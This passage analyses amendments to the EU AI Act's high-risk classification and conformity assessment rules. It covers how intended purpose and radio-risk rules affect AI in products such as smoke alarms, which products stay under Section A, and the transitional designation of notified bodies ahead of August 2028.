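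The provider determines the intended purpose of its system, so a company might wrongly describe a safety feature as a convenience. The second rule limits this because an authority can look at what happens when the feature fails. The rule also means that the unions' fear of a much weaker definition has only partly come true. The number of high-risk systems will fall mainly where companies or authorities had read the old definition too broadly.

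The rule on radio risks is reasonable for a wireless speaker with an AI assistant, but it could have an odd result for a wireless smoke alarm that uses AI to tell smoke from steam. The AI clearly has a safety function, yet the system is not high-risk by this route if only the alarm's radio needs an outside check.

The changes also affect AI outside products, because the new rules apply to the whole AI Act. Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, as high-risk. An operator that uses AI only to reduce the energy consumption of its pumps can now argue more easily that the system is not high-risk.

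### Who checks the products that stay in Section A

Manufacturers of these products keep using the assessment procedures in the relevant product laws. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The agreement confirms that adding high-risk AI does not force the manufacturer to use a notified body where the product law does not require one.

In practice, many makers may still need a notified body. They can assess their own products only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If neither is ready by August 2028, a toy maker that has always checked its own toys may have to pay a notified body.

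Notified bodies qualified to check AI may also be scarce. The agreement keeps the single application that Parliament had deleted, but only where the product law provides for such a procedure. A body that works under several Section A laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

Bodies that already check products under these laws may temporarily assess high-risk AI if an authority has verified their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the omnibus taking effect, or by late January 2028. According to a recital, their temporary power also lasts 18 months, so it would expire six months before the rules for AI in products start. The article sets a deadline only for the application, so a body that applies in time can argue that it may continue. A manufacturer planning a launch for August 2028 would be wise to confirm this beforehand.
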